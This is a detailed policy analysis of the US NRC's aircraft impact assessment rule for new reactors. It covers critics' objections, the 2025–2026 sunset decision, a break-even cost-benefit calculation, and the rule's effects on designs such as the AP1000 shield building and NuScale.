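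Pilgrim Watch asked the NRC to show with 95% confidence that existing plants were adequately protected, and to give its evidence to a panel of independent experts. The panel would follow the model of a National Academies review of spent fuel, which produced a public report without the sensitive details. The NRC answered that no law required 95% confidence, but did not explain why it would not use a panel. The panel was probably the critics' most practical proposal on secrecy, because it would have allowed an independent check without giving attackers the crash parameters.

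Greenpeace suggested a federal advisory committee to review new designs. The NRC objected that waiting for a committee's report would delay the rule too long for it to affect designs already under review. But the agency could have issued the rule first and asked a committee to examine the assessments later. Instead, it relied mainly on its own inspectors to scrutinize the full calculations. The limits on licensing hearings, which the law firm Winston & Strawn had asked the NRC to clarify, left the public few ways to challenge the inspectors' work.

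### Which objections concern the method

Most of these objections are compatible with assuming a crash. The NRC could apply the same assumed crash to operating plants, require both core cooling and an intact containment, or demand more margin without estimating how often attacks will happen. It could also make the crash a design basis event, as it has done with pipe breaks. Pilgrim Watch wanted the NRC to deal with attacks "by deterministic means". Lochbaum and Lyman's zone test would go further than the NRC's rule by assuming the damage as well as the crash.

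Secrecy is more closely connected to the method. A regulator can publish the size of the earthquake that a plant must survive, because publishing it doesn't affect earthquakes. If the NRC published the exact crash assumed under the rule, an attacker could look for a worse one. The zone test might need less secrecy about the aircraft, but the regulator would still have to decide how much of a plant each zone covered, and publishing that could also help an attacker.

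The objections to the choice of aircraft raise a more basic problem for the method. A larger aircraft would make the test stricter, but however severe the chosen crash, an attacker could still try something else. Northern Lights Engineering, a consulting firm, wanted designers to consider aircraft as large as a Boeing 747 and the NRC to review the choice as aircraft and threats changed. The New York Attorney General's office wanted the rule to cover smaller aircraft, which could carry explosives, and Beyond Nuclear and Pilgrim Watch wanted it to cover several such aircraft attacking together. The NRC kept to one large airliner without explosives.

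## The case that the rule is not worth its cost

Opponents of the aircraft impact rule can argue that the extra protection costs more than it is worth, since the NRC considers plants adequately protected without it. They can argue this while accepting that an airliner might hit a reactor and that a tougher building would help. The NRC itself took this position in 2025, although it had expected the rule to be cheap when adopting it.

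### The 2009 estimate

In its regulatory analysis of the 2009 rule's costs and benefits, the NRC estimated a cost of about $415,000 per applicant and a total of $4.9 million to $6.0 million in present value, which discounts future spending. A large reactor costs billions of dollars, so the requirement looked very cheap.

The NRC explained in 2026 that the earlier analysis concentrated on large water-cooled reactors, whose robust containments already gave them a good deal of protection against aircraft. The estimate was low partly for this reason, since most of the expected cost was for the assessment and the agency's review of it, not for extra concrete or steel.

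The NRC had also thought it unlikely that anyone would apply for a new construction permit or operating license in the next 20 years. Companies have since filed several applications for construction permits, and the NRC lists that assumption among those that no longer hold. More applicants would raise the rule's total cost, but roughly in proportion to the number of protected plants they build. The cost per plant would rise only if each design served fewer plants, which could happen if many companies use their own designs and build only one or two plants from each.

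The NRC judged that the rule's benefits, chiefly better knowledge, outweighed its costs, but it did not quantify the benefits. That judgement was reasonable at $415,000 per applicant. The main question now is whether the rule would still be worthwhile at $5 million or $50 million, and the agency has no way to tell without an estimate of the benefits.

### How the rule came to have an end date

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14270, which required the NRC and other agencies to put expiry dates on regulations, so that a rule would lapse unless the agency decided it was still worth having. The order exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". The NRC concluded that this and other limits excluded the vast majority of its rules, but it picked out several that it considered unused or out of date.

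The NRC published that list on December 3, 2025. Besides the aircraft rule, it included hearing procedures that nobody had used, a certification process for an obsolete method of enriching uranium, and rules against trespassing on the agency's property. The aircraft rule fit poorly with these items because designers were still using it, and the NRC had inspected NuScale's aircraft assessment as recently as March 2025.

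The agency used a direct final rule, a fast procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. Such a rule takes effect automatically unless someone submits a significant adverse comment, meaning an objection serious enough to need a substantive answer. The aircraft provision drew several such comments, so the NRC (2026) withdrew it on January 8, 2026, the day the whole package was due to take effect.

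By its final count, the NRC received 15 public submissions, 6 of which contained significant adverse comments on the aircraft rule. Those six came from the states of Nevada and New York, the Institute for Policy Integrity, and three private citizens (Fred Schofer, Barry Quigley and Stewart Schneider). The NRC answered the comments by topic in April, without saying who had raised each objection.

The sunset package also had supporters, but they said little about aircraft. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance was "generally supportive" and suggested changes only to two other provisions. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, backed end dates for outdated and duplicative rules, but in its *Advocacy Comments on NRC's Sunset Rule* it also urged the NRC to illustrate the benefits of ending them. For the aircraft rule, the NRC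 had offered only a short assertion in December that the cost "would not be justified by the increase in safety for future reactors". It prepared no regulatory analysis because it considered the sunset rule an administrative step.

In April the NRC conceded that it had given no details to support that sentence. It then wrote early in one document that it was "not clear" the cost was justified, and later in the same document that it expected the costs not to be justified. The difference matters because an agency that is merely unsure whether a rule is worthwhile would normally do the analysis before setting a date for the rule to end.

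The agency also argued that the president's order was a sufficient reason by itself, because it left the NRC no discretion over whether to issue a sunset rule. That is hard to reconcile with what the NRC said about the order's reach. In December it said the regulations it had selected were outside the order's scope, and in April it said they fell within the order's "spirit and intent". The order explains why the NRC was looking for rules to end, but the reasons for choosing this one have to come from the agency's arguments about what the rule costs and adds.

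### Whether other rules do the same job

One of those arguments is that the aircraft rule now duplicates other regulations. The NRC wrote that regulations it had issued since 2009 require applicants to address aircraft hazards both inside and outside the design basis. It relied mainly on 10 CFR 50.155, which requires planning for large fires and explosions, and on Part 53, the new licensing route based on risk assessment.

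Several commenters replied that 10 CFR 50.155 deals with natural disasters and with how staff respond to damage, not with plant design. They added that the NRC meant the regulation to complement the aircraft rule when adopting it in 2019. The agency was right to reject the point about natural disasters. Paragraph (b)(1) covers them, but paragraph (b)(2) covers the loss of large areas to fire and explosion, including from an aircraft impact. On the difference between design and response, the agency conceded only that the two rules have "slightly different objectives".

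"Slightly" understates the difference. A plan for bringing in pumps and hoses does not move a cable out of a vulnerable building. The overlap has also existed since 2009. The NRC first put the fire and explosion duty into its regulations that March, three months before it issued the aircraft rule. It called the two rules "complementary in scope and objective" and kept both. When it moved the duty to 10 CFR 50.155 in 2019, it said it intended no substantive change. So if this duty makes the aircraft rule unnecessary now, it also did in 2009.

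Part 53 is at least a later development, but in December it was still only a proposal. Commenters objected that the NRC could not rely on a rule it had not issued. The agency agreed about the timing but said it had cited Part 53 to illustrate an "evolution in thought" about events beyond the design basis. However, the draft it cited in December as evidence that designers no longer needed an aircraft requirement still contained one. The NRC removed that requirement later.

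The final Part 53 has no such requirement. The NRC reasons that applicants must do a comprehensive risk assessment covering internal and external hazards, and must consider how to mitigate the kind of broad damage an airliner could cause. A risk assessment may well reveal some of the same weaknesses, such as two sets of safety equipment that depend on cables in one room, since an ordinary fire there could disable both. But it ranks these weaknesses by how often they are likely to cause a failure. Without a frequency for deliberate crashes, an analyst has no obvious way to credit a thicker outer wall for stopping one.

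Commenters also argued that ending the rule could weaken safety standards. The NRC answered that adequate protection would remain. That is probably the right legal test for whether the agency may end the rule, but it does not address the objection that people living near new plants would lose protection above that minimum. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the protection costs.

### Protections already in a design

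One commenter warned that without the rule, owners could remove the analyses and features on which their approvals had relied. The NRC agreed that certain owners could change features related to aircraft impacts, but they would have to follow 10 CFR 50.59, the general regulation that determines when an owner may alter a plant without asking the agency first. That regulation requires owners to evaluate the safety effects of a change, which the NRC considers enough to maintain adequate protection.

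The agency also quoted its 2009 statement that the rule achieved its goal once a design included aircraft protection. But paragraph (c) of the rule, which covers later changes, would have little purpose unless the NRC also wanted that protection to stay.

A separate proposal could widen this gap. In its July 2026 licensing overhaul, the NRC proposed letting owners use core damage frequency and large early release frequency to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of equipment failures. Suppose a designer added a wall solely to stop an airliner, and the plant's risk assessment leaves out deliberate attacks. The owner could cut a large opening in that wall, and neither frequency would change unless the wall also protected against something else, such as a tornado. The other tests in 10 CFR 50.59 would still apply, but none specifically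 concerns aircraft.

### Why newer reactors might pay more

The NRC's best argument concerns the reactors that companies now want to build. Many are small, and some use coolants other than water. According to the NRC, these designs may eliminate or greatly reduce the potential for an energetic release, in which built-up energy drives radioactive material out of the reactor. They may therefore not need a containment like that of a large water-cooled plant. Leaving it out saves a lot of money but also removes a thick structure that is good at stopping aircraft.

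Such a designer would have to pay for aircraft protection separately. The agency therefore expects the cost for advanced reactors to be "substantially greater" than it assumed in 2009. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the old estimate, which covered plants that already had most of the protection for other reasons. Having to add a heavy shell could also cancel much of the saving that makes a small reactor attractive.

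But the rule could also do more to improve a design with less built-in protection. The NRC admitted that leaving out a heavy containment may reduce inherent protection from aircraft, but said that a smaller plant and passive safety, such as cooling by natural circulation without pumps, would at least partly make up for this. A small building is harder to hit, and a reactor that cools itself has fewer cables and pumps to lose. If those features are good enough, the design may meet the acceptance criteria without an expensive shell, because the rule accepts a cooled core instead of an intact containment. The cost would then be much lower than the NRC fears. Costs are likely to be high mainly for designs whose cooling would not survive the crash, and those designs need protection most.

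The argument from energetic releases is also open to some doubt. A reactor with little pressure inside may be unable to expel its fuel, but an airliner would add energy through its impact and burning jet fuel. The NRC made a related point in the same document, that an attack could put kinetic energy into a spent fuel pool independently of the heat from the fuel. How much this matters depends on the fuel, since some types would probably retain their radioactive material through a severe fire, and a small reactor usually has less of it to release.

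Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on the cost of protection, how much protection lowers the chance of damage, the size of the loss, and the attack rate. For newer reactors, protection may cost more and the loss may be smaller, which both favor repeal, but protection may also lower the chance of damage more, which favors the rule. The NRC gave no figures for any of the four quantities.

### How likely an attack would have to be

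The NRC returned to the likelihood of an attack when it claimed that better aviation security since 2009 had made a crash "significantly less likely". It gave no number, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came after the rule, since Kent Halac had already cited hardened cockpit doors in his comments on the 2007 proposal.

Even so, likelihood is a legitimate consideration in deciding whether to keep a rule. A rough estimate of the attack rate is enough if it shows whether the rate is above or below the level at which the protection pays for itself, and that break-even level is easy to calculate.

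In an average year, protection saves

attack rate × fall in the chance of damage × loss

Multiplying by the plant's years of operation gives the total saving. The protection breaks even when this equals its cost, so

break-even attack rate = cost / (loss × fall in the chance of damage × years)

Take a loss of $100 billion, a fall in the chance of damage from, say, 60% to 10%, and 60 years of operation. Apart from the $415,000 estimate and the 60 years, the numbers here are invented for illustration, and at first there is no discounting of future losses. For the NRC's 2009 cost per applicant, the result is

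$415,000 / ($100 billion × 0.5 × 60) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ attacks per reactor-year

That is one attack in about 7 million reactor-years, close to the 10⁻⁷ level at which the NRC stops considering accidental crashes. If protection costs $50 million instead, the break-even rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one attack in 60,000 reactor-years. The table adds two cases less favorable to the rule and converts each rate into attacks on a fleet of 100 reactors.

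| Cost of protection | Loss if damaged | Fall in chance of damage | Break-even rate per reactor-year | Same rate across 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $415,000 | $100 billion | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | One attack in 72,000 years |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | One attack in 600 years |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 0.05 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | One attack in 60 years |
| $50 million | $5 billion | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | One attack in 30 years |

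In the first row, someone would have to be very confident that attacks are rare to call the rule a waste of money. One attack every 10,000 years across 100 reactors would more than justify it. The last row is closer to the small reactors the NRC has in mind, with an expensive shell and less radioactive material to release. In that row, the rule is worth its cost only if attacks are fairly common.

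The first row is too favorable to the rule in one respect. The $415,000 mostly pays for a study, which can halve the risk only if it reveals something the designer can fix for very little money, such as a badly placed cable. If the design would have passed anyway, the only benefit is the knowledge gained, and the chance of damage does not fall, however often attacks happen. On the other hand, one study of a standard design can serve many plants. If five plants use the design, the break-even rate falls to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. A concrete shell offers no such saving, because every owner has to build one.

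Discounting also makes the rule look worse, because the costs come before the plant opens and the benefits are spread over decades. At 7% a year, 60 years of benefits are worth about as much as 14 years of undiscounted benefits, and the break-even rates rise just over fourfold, to 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a cost of $415,000 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a cost of $50 million. At 3%, the break-even rates roughly double. The NRC used both discount rates in its draft analysis of the July 2026 overhaul. They reduced the estimated net savings from $1.86 billion to $802 million at 7% and $1.26 billion at 3%.

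The test also shows why "significantly less likely" is not enough to decide whether a measure is worth buying. Suppose better security has cut the attack rate from 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year to 10⁻⁵. Without discounting, the $50 million protection in the second row was worth buying at the old rate but is not at the new one. The $415,000 assessment is still worth buying, and would remain so unless the rate fell about another 70-fold.

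The historical record does not show which row of the table applies. The US has run roughly 100 reactors for the 25 years since 2001, or about 2,500 reactor-years, without an airliner attack on any of them. If attacks came at a steady rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years, the highest rate in the table, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing none in that time. The record is therefore compatible with every break-even rate in the table. Attackers also do not act at a steady rate, which makes the record an even weaker guide.

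Some of the test's other omissions understate the case for the rule, and some overstate it. The test leaves out lives and fear, unless the $100 billion includes them, and it assumes that society should spend up to the expected loss and no more, although many people would pay extra to avoid a rare disaster. It also leaves out the harm done if the requirement delays a reactor or makes it too expensive to build, and the possibility that the owner could prevent more harm by spending the same $50 million on reducing some other danger.

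On these numbers, the case for repeal is weak when the rule requires only an inexpensive assessment, and much stronger when it requires expensive construction on a small reactor. This suggests changing the rule for designs that cannot meet it cheaply. The NRC could limit how much a designer has to spend, or require the assessment but make the expensive features optional, much as it proposed in 2007. It could also grant exemptions, as it had expected to do for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The April notice does not discuss any of these options.

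### Where the rule stands

As of early December 2026, the aircraft impact rule is still in force. It will lapse on April 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it, which the agency may do as often as it thinks appropriate, for up to five years at a time. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reported that the agency "has sunset" the rule for 2027, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) described the decision more precisely, as sunsetting the requirements "on a conditional basis".

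Several commenters said the NRC could not end the rule without a formal cost-benefit analysis. The NRC agreed, but said it had so far only added a date. It promised a full regulatory analysis, with public comment on it, before removing the rule.

That promise is in the agency's explanation, but under the regulation itself the rule lapses if the NRC makes no decision. Supporters of the rule therefore have to persuade the agency to act before a deadline, when normally the agency would have to justify a repeal. This would matter less if the NRC had already published a good analysis for them to answer.

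The agency said it would announce the comment opportunity in a separate notice, but it is unclear whether it has. Just over four months remain before the rule lapses, and a 60-day comment period would take up about half of that time.

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), eleven state attorneys general opposed the NRC's July 2026 licensing overhaul and called its 45-day comment period "woefully insufficient". They pointed out that the agency had issued more than two dozen rulemakings since January, and that it had once allowed 120 days for comments on Part 53 alone. The overhaul is a much larger proposal than the aircraft rule, but the same state offices and advocacy groups would have to find time for both.

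Part 53 became part of the regulations on April 15, 2026, according to the State Attorneys General. Extending 10 CFR 50.150 would not put an aircraft requirement back into Part 53. If the NRC keeps the aircraft rule for the older licensing routes, two companies with similar reactors could face different requirements depending on the route they choose. A designer facing a large bill for aircraft protection would have a reason to prefer Part 53, although the comprehensive risk assessment it requires also costs money.

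The aircraft rule is not among the major provisions listed in the July 2026 overhaul, but the overhaul's frequency-based definitions would change what happens if the rule lapses. In slides for an August 5 public meeting, the NRC described a lowest category of events that would receive "no regulatory treatment" unless a regulation requires designers to evaluate them.

The agency estimated that it would publish the final version in December 2026. The new definitions would be mandatory for applications filed at least 180 days after that version takes effect, which would be mid-2027 at the earliest, and the aircraft rule may have lapsed by then.

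## What the rule changed in reactor designs

In 2009 the NRC expected the aircraft impact rule to make new plants tougher at little cost. Designers did strengthen plants against aircraft, in one case by replacing the walls of a major building, which probably cost far more than the NRC had allowed for. It is less clear how much of this the rule caused, because some companies acted before it was final.

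The fullest record concerns the AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor from the American company Westinghouse.

### The AP1000's new shield building

The AP1000's core sits inside a steel containment vessel, and a tall cylindrical shield building surrounds the vessel. The shield building protects the vessel from storms, blocks radiation, and forms part of the cooling system. In an accident, water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the hot vessel and evaporates. Air drawn in through openings high in the wall carries the heat out through the roof, without pumps. The tank holds 6.7 million pounds (about 3,000 tonnes) of water, and the wall has to support that weight high above the ground, even during an earthquake.

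The NRC first certified the AP1000 with a shield building of reinforced concrete. *AP1000 Shield Building* (Bevilacqua 2009), a presentation by Westinghouse's vice president of engineering, says that the agency then "challenged" designers to meet tougher standards for aircraft. Mainly in response, Westinghouse made much of the wall from steel-concrete composite modules, each with two steel plates joined by tie bars and concrete between them. The presentation lists better aircraft resistance as a benefit, but also says that the modules suited factory construction and that the Japanese nuclear industry commonly used the technique.

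The redesign also began before the rule existed. In an October 2009 press release, an NRC official said the agency had been discussing the shield building with Westinghouse since October 2008. Those discussions began four months before the Commission settled the acceptance criteria and eight months before it published the rule. The 2007 proposal would have exempted the AP1000 as one of the four designs already certified. Westinghouse was responding to the NRC's encouragement, and perhaps to the prospect of a stricter rule. The final rule then made aircraft protection compulsory for the American utilities that had applied to build the AP1000.

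Westinghouse claimed to have done more than the rule required. Its *Response to Request For Additional Information (RAI)* includes a draft of the AP1000's safety documents, which states that after a crash the core would stay cooled and both the containment and the spent fuel pool would stay intact. For the reactor itself, either core cooling or an intact containment would have been enough. Because the crash figures are secret, outsiders cannot calculate how the original concrete wall would have performed in the same crash. The new wall may have been needed to meet the rule, or it may only have added margin.

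### Repairs for earthquakes and storms

The NRC's main objections to the new wall concerned design basis loads, such as those from earthquakes and tornadoes, and had little to do with aircraft. On October 15, 2009, the NRC told Westinghouse to modify the shield building to ensure that it would work under those loads. Westinghouse had to show that the plates, bars and concrete of each module would act as a unit, and that the connections between the composite and ordinary concrete sections would hold. It also had to provide either a test or a validated method of analysis to support its design for the ring that anchors the roof to the wall.

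Ed Cummins, another Westinghouse vice president, said in Electricity Forum's *Westinghouse plant design rejected* that designing the wall to withstand an airliner had led the NRC's staff to question whether it could withstand natural hazards. The company brought in outside experts from six organizations and began testing, mostly on full-scale models of small parts of the structure.

The main changes to the AP1000 can be sorted by the hazard that prompted them:

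| Change | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Composite modules in place of much of the reinforced concrete | Aircraft |
| Fire barriers that can resist a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch | Aircraft |
| More tie bars and thicker steel plates in the modules | Earthquakes and storms |
| Better connections between composite and ordinary concrete | Earthquakes and storms |
| A stronger ring at the top of the wall and a redesigned roof | Earthquakes and storms |

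Some of the changes for earthquakes and storms were still indirect results of the aircraft requirement, because a wall made entirely of reinforced concrete would not have needed extra tie bars between steel plates or connections between two kinds of wall. The AP1000 is an example of why Klein had wanted designers to be able to weigh aircraft protection against earthquake resistance, since a change that helps with one hazard can create new doubts about another.

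### John Ma's dissent

By late 2010 most of the NRC's reviewers were satisfied, but John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the agency, refused to agree with the safety evaluation. In *Dissenting View on the AP1000 Shield Building Safety Evaluation Report* (Ma, 2010), he accepted the changes to the roof, the ring and the connections but objected to a type of module that made up about 60% of the composite wall.

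Westinghouse used two main types of module. Module 1, for the most heavily loaded areas, had tie bars spaced at about one-sixth of the wall's thickness. Module 2, for everywhere else, had them at about half the thickness. In a three-foot-thick wall, for example, the bars would be about 6 inches apart in Module 1 and about 18 inches apart in Module 2.

The tie bars help the wall resist shear. An aircraft or debris thrown by a tornado causes shear by pushing one part of the wall inward past the part next to it. The steel plates make the wall very strong in bending, so without enough tie bars it will fail in shear first. Shear failures tend to be brittle, meaning the wall breaks suddenly instead of bending and absorbing energy. Ma cited an American Concrete Institute code under which a wall designed for impact should be at least 20% stronger in shear than in bending.

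Ductility is the ability to bend without breaking. Engineers measure it by dividing how far a structure has moved when it fails by how far it had moved when its steel began to yield. Frank Vecchio, whose advice is attached to Ma's dissent, suggested a test for the shield building in which engineers would push a module back and forth for three cycles at three times its yield displacement. The module should lose no more than 20% of its strength. If it began to yield at 10 millimetres, for example, they would push it to 30 millimetres.

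Module 1 passed the tests that Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed on. Module 2 failed in a brittle manner before its main shear test was complete. The NRC's two consultants on earthquake design recommended using Module 1 throughout, or replacing Module 2 with a design that met the ductility criteria. Westinghouse kept Module 2, arguing that the loads where it was used were too low for the wall to need ductility.

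Ma's formal objection concerned design basis events, but he made the same argument about aircraft. If an aircraft punched a hole in a ductile wall, the surrounding wall could carry the load, but he wrote that in Module 2 the impact "could shatter the wall as it does to a glass cup".

Thomas Bergman, the NRC manager who answered him, agreed that Ma's changes would make the building stronger but said the regulations did not require them. The concrete code was guidance and was not written for composite walls. Westinghouse calculated that the wall would not begin to yield in the design basis earthquake. In a simulation with loads about three times as great, Module 1 yielded first, which kept the forces in Module 2 well below its strength. Bergman also cited the aircraft assessment, which had found that an airliner would not break through the wall where Westinghouse used Module 2.

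The two sides disagreed mainly about how far to trust the calculations. Bergman thought the margin was large enough to cover any errors. Ma thought a building with such an irregular shape and a new kind of wall needed ductility because the calculations might be wrong. Vecchio's advice supported Ma on the general principle, although Vecchio acknowledged that the relevant part of the code mainly concerned frames of beams and columns, not cylindrical shells.

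Bergman's reply was fairly strong on earthquakes because Westinghouse had tested the wall well beyond the design basis, at least on a computer. It was weaker on aircraft. The NRC had already found mistakes in the aircraft assessment when it released the reply in December 2010, and it soon found a problem with the crash simulation.

The NRC accepted Module 2 without resolving Ma's objection. The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002* records that an employee later challenged the shield building again, through a formal process in which a three-person panel reviews a disagreement.

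### Errors in the AP1000's aircraft assessment

The NRC first inspected Westinghouse's assessment in the autumn of 2010, with help from Sandia National Laboratories. NRC's *AP1000 Pressurized Water Reactor Design Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection* (2010) lists several shortcomings:

- Westinghouse had left out a second strike on the south wall of the auxiliary building, which adjoins the shield building, and had not analysed another possible weak point there.
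- It had not properly analysed how fire could spread into the space around the containment.
- It had relied on a water tank and on equipment in the turbine building without justifying this.
- It had counted on a fire barrier rated for less than three hours.
- It had not adequately assessed how vibration would affect the supports of a shield plate.

Westinghouse had also counted on five walls to resist the pressure of a fireball, but its design document listed only two of them with the necessary rating. A builder works from the design document, so the other three walls could have been built without the strength the assessment assumed. The NRC treated these errors together as one violation, at the least serious of its four levels, and told Westinghouse to look for similar errors in parts of the assessment that inspectors had not examined.

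In 2011 inspectors returned to examine the crash simulation. The program divides the wall into small blocks and calculates their movement in short time steps. Both must be small enough that shrinking them further would not materially change the answer, a condition called convergence. Westinghouse's peer reviewers had already warned that the results might not be conservative. The company checked a simplified section of wall, but only over a narrow range of time steps, and concluded that the simulation was sound. The NRC's *AP1000 Pressurized Water Reactor Design Followup Inspection of the Aircraft Impact Assessment* (2011) found that this check did not show whether the main calculation had converged, and the agency issued a second violation.

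Westinghouse repeated the analysis over a wider range. The wall deformed more than in the original calculation, but the strains stayed below NEI's failure limits and the aircraft did not break through. The inspectors accepted this result. It supports Bergman's conclusion about Module 2, but NEI's limits contain no safety margin, and the larger deformation brought the wall closer to them.

The inspection forced Westinghouse to find out whether its most important result was right. A voluntary assessment, which Klein expected vendors to do for designs already certified, might never have received that check. In 2015 and 2016, the NRC also inspected how Westinghouse considered the effects of later AP1000 design changes on the aircraft assessment, including changes for the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina.

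### What the AP1000 changes cost

In 2009 the NRC estimated a cost of about $415,000 per applicant. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that would pay for roughly 2,000 hours of engineering, or about one engineer for a year. Westinghouse's new wall for the AP1000 required far more work, even though the AP1000 is the kind of large water-cooled reactor on which the NRC had based its estimate. One possible defense of the estimate is that Westinghouse had already decided on the wall, so the rule added only the assessment. The estimate would then leave out costs that resulted from the NRC's earlier pressure.

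The strongest claims about cost come from Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear website. Its article *NRC's imposition of Aircraft Impact rule played a major role* blames the rule for delays at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and for the failure of V.C. Summer, which its owners abandoned after spending $9 billion. It argues that the new shield building required three more revisions of the design document and changes to the foundations. Engineers who should have been finishing the detailed design were instead reworking parts they had thought were complete. Georgia's utility regulator had approved the Vogtle project in March 2009, based on the earlier design.

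This account of how the requirement caused delay is plausible, but it overstates the importance of June 2009. Westinghouse and the NRC had been discussing the shield building for five months before Georgia approved the project. Atomic Insights itself reports that a senior NRC official said the staff had made its plans clear and that Westinghouse should have started revising the design earlier.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. Westinghouse applied to amend the certification in May 2007. Power Magazine reported in 2009 that the NRC expected to finish its review by December 2010. In ENR's *AP1000 reactor design issues concern NRC*, the contractor Shaw said it expected no delay. The NRC published the amended certification on December 30, 2011, about a year later than expected.

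The shield building probably accounts for much of that year, but other problems contributed. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC* reported that in 2011 the NRC also raised questions about the peak pressure inside the containment during an accident. The amendment had other purposes, such as standardizing parts of the design that each utility would otherwise have settled separately, so the NRC would have had a substantial review to do even without the aircraft rule.

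The two Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years behind schedule. Even if the aircraft requirement caused all of the one-year delay in certification, most of the seven years had other causes. Readers discussing the Atomic Insights article pointed to badly made modules from a factory in Louisiana, some of which workers had to repair at the construction site.

Atomic Insights also compares the American projects with four AP1000s in China, which took over two years less to build. The American plants had a different shield building, but they also had different contractors, suppliers and workers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. Atomic Insights acknowledges that the new shield building was "somewhat easier to construct" than the original, which would offset some of the cost.

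Neither the NRC and Westinghouse documents on the dispute nor Atomic Insights gives a dollar figure for the redesign. It very probably cost well over $415,000, but there is no good basis for saying whether it cost $10 million or several hundred million.

### Other large water-cooled reactors

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) went through two aircraft impact assessments. The company running the South Texas Project applied to amend the ABWR's certification on June 30, 2009, less than three weeks after the NRC published the rule. NRC inspectors examined the company's assessment in 2010 and found a violation. GE Hitachi, a reactor vendor, applied separately in December 2010 to renew the certification. The NRC inspected GE Hitachi's assessment in 2016, and the NRC's *2017 Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspection Reports* lists a follow-up visit to check that the vendor had corrected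 a violation.

The ABWR is the clearest case of the rule itself prompting work on an existing design, because the South Texas company could not get a license without that work. Addressing aircraft impact in the design certification was supposed to avoid repeated work, but two companies assessed versions of the ABWR.

The rule probably deserves less credit for the basic layout of three other designs:

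- The ESBWR, also from GE Hitachi, cools its core by natural circulation. GE had chosen this approach before the rule, and the NRC was already reviewing the design in 2009.
- The U.S. EPR, AREVA's American version of a European reactor, was already robust by UniStar's account. AREVA still had to do the assessment, and NRC's *2013 Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspection Reports* records an inspection at its offices in Virginia.
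- The APR1400 is a South Korean reactor that Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power developed for its home market before seeking American certification. The NRC inspected its aircraft assessment in 2017.

For these three designs, the rule's most certain effect was that each company had to analyse an aircraft crash and describe the design's protections to the NRC. It may also have led to changes in walls, doors or cable routes, but the basic layouts predate the rule.

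Nobody has built any of these designs in the United States. Vogtle's two AP1000s are the only completed American power reactors to which the rule has applied, so most of the robustness it produced exists only in design documents.

### NuScale

NuScale's small reactors are better evidence of how the rule can affect a design when designers know about it early. Each reactor sits in its own steel containment vessel, and the vessels stand in a shared pool of water inside one reactor building.

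The engineering firm Structural Integrity Associates worked on the building from 2015 to 2019. Kjolsing explains in *Aircraft Impact Assessments for NUSCALE Power* that the firm both developed structural details for the building and assessed aircraft strikes on it. The engineers could therefore use what they learned from a simulated crash before construction began, which was the rule's main purpose.

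NuScale told inspectors that, to comply with the rule, it had added key features meant to preserve core cooling, the containment and the spent fuel pool. According to NRC's *NuScale Power, LLC., Design Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection* (2019), the company analysed 19 structural cases and found that an aircraft would not break through the reactor building or tear the pool's steel liner. Concrete barriers, and fire barriers rated for three hours and 5 pounds per square inch, protect the building's exterior openings. NuScale concluded that fire would not reach the equipment needed to cool the core and the spent fuel. It also assumed that the plant would have no outside electricity, although NEI's method allows designers to count on outside power in some cases.

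If the reactor is running, a system that carries decay heat to the pool keeps the core cooled. During refuelling, the pool covers the part of the reactor that contains the core. The cooling system and the pool are both basic parts of the plant, so the rule is more likely to have led to the barriers at the openings than to the cooling design. The building must also withstand earthquakes and hold the pool, so it is hard to say how much of its concrete is there because of aircraft.

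The inspectors found one violation. NuScale's assessment relied partly on the emergency core cooling system, but its safety report did not list that system among the features that protect against an aircraft impact. NuScale corrected this by revising its documents to rely only on the decay heat system, without changing the plant. The rule's controls on design changes apply to the features credited in the safety report, so an owner who later alters the emergency cooling system does not have to consider aircraft impacts.

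John Ma objected to this building too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building* describes his warning that it might collapse in an earthquake stronger than its design basis. The NRC dismissed the objection in April 2021. His argument did not depend on aircraft. A building that an airliner cannot penetrate may still be weak in an earthquake, because an earthquake shakes the entire structure at once.

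NuScale later submitted a revised design, the US460. The NRC inspected the aircraft assessment for the design in March 2025 and approved the design that May, as announced in the NRC's *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant* (2025).

### Reactors that do not use water as a coolant

The NRC argued in 2026 that aircraft protection would cost more for newer reactors, but this argument mainly concerns designs unlike any of those above. TerraPower's Natrium reactor uses liquid sodium as its coolant, X-energy's Xe-100 uses helium gas, and Kairos Power's reactor uses molten salt.

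The NRC's index of aircraft inspections, last updated in August 2026, lists only one since 2019, at NuScale. A company can do an assessment, describe it in an application or ask for an exemption without an inspection, so the index does not show whether TerraPower or X-energy has done any of these. The rule covers only power reactors, so it does not apply to Kairos's first reactor, Hermes, which is a test reactor.

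The acceptance criteria would be awkward to apply to all three designs. The Xe-100 and the Kairos reactor use fuel particles with tough coatings meant to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. Their designers can argue that the coatings serve much of the function of a containment building. But the rule does not mention fuel coatings, so the designer of a reactor without a conventional containment would have to show that the core stays cooled, or ask the NRC for an exemption or different criteria.

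Passive cooling could make it fairly easy to keep the core cool. But a reactor that loses its heat to the surrounding air needs openings to let in outside air, and wreckage or burning fuel could block them. The AP1000's designers faced a similar problem with the air inlets in its shield building.

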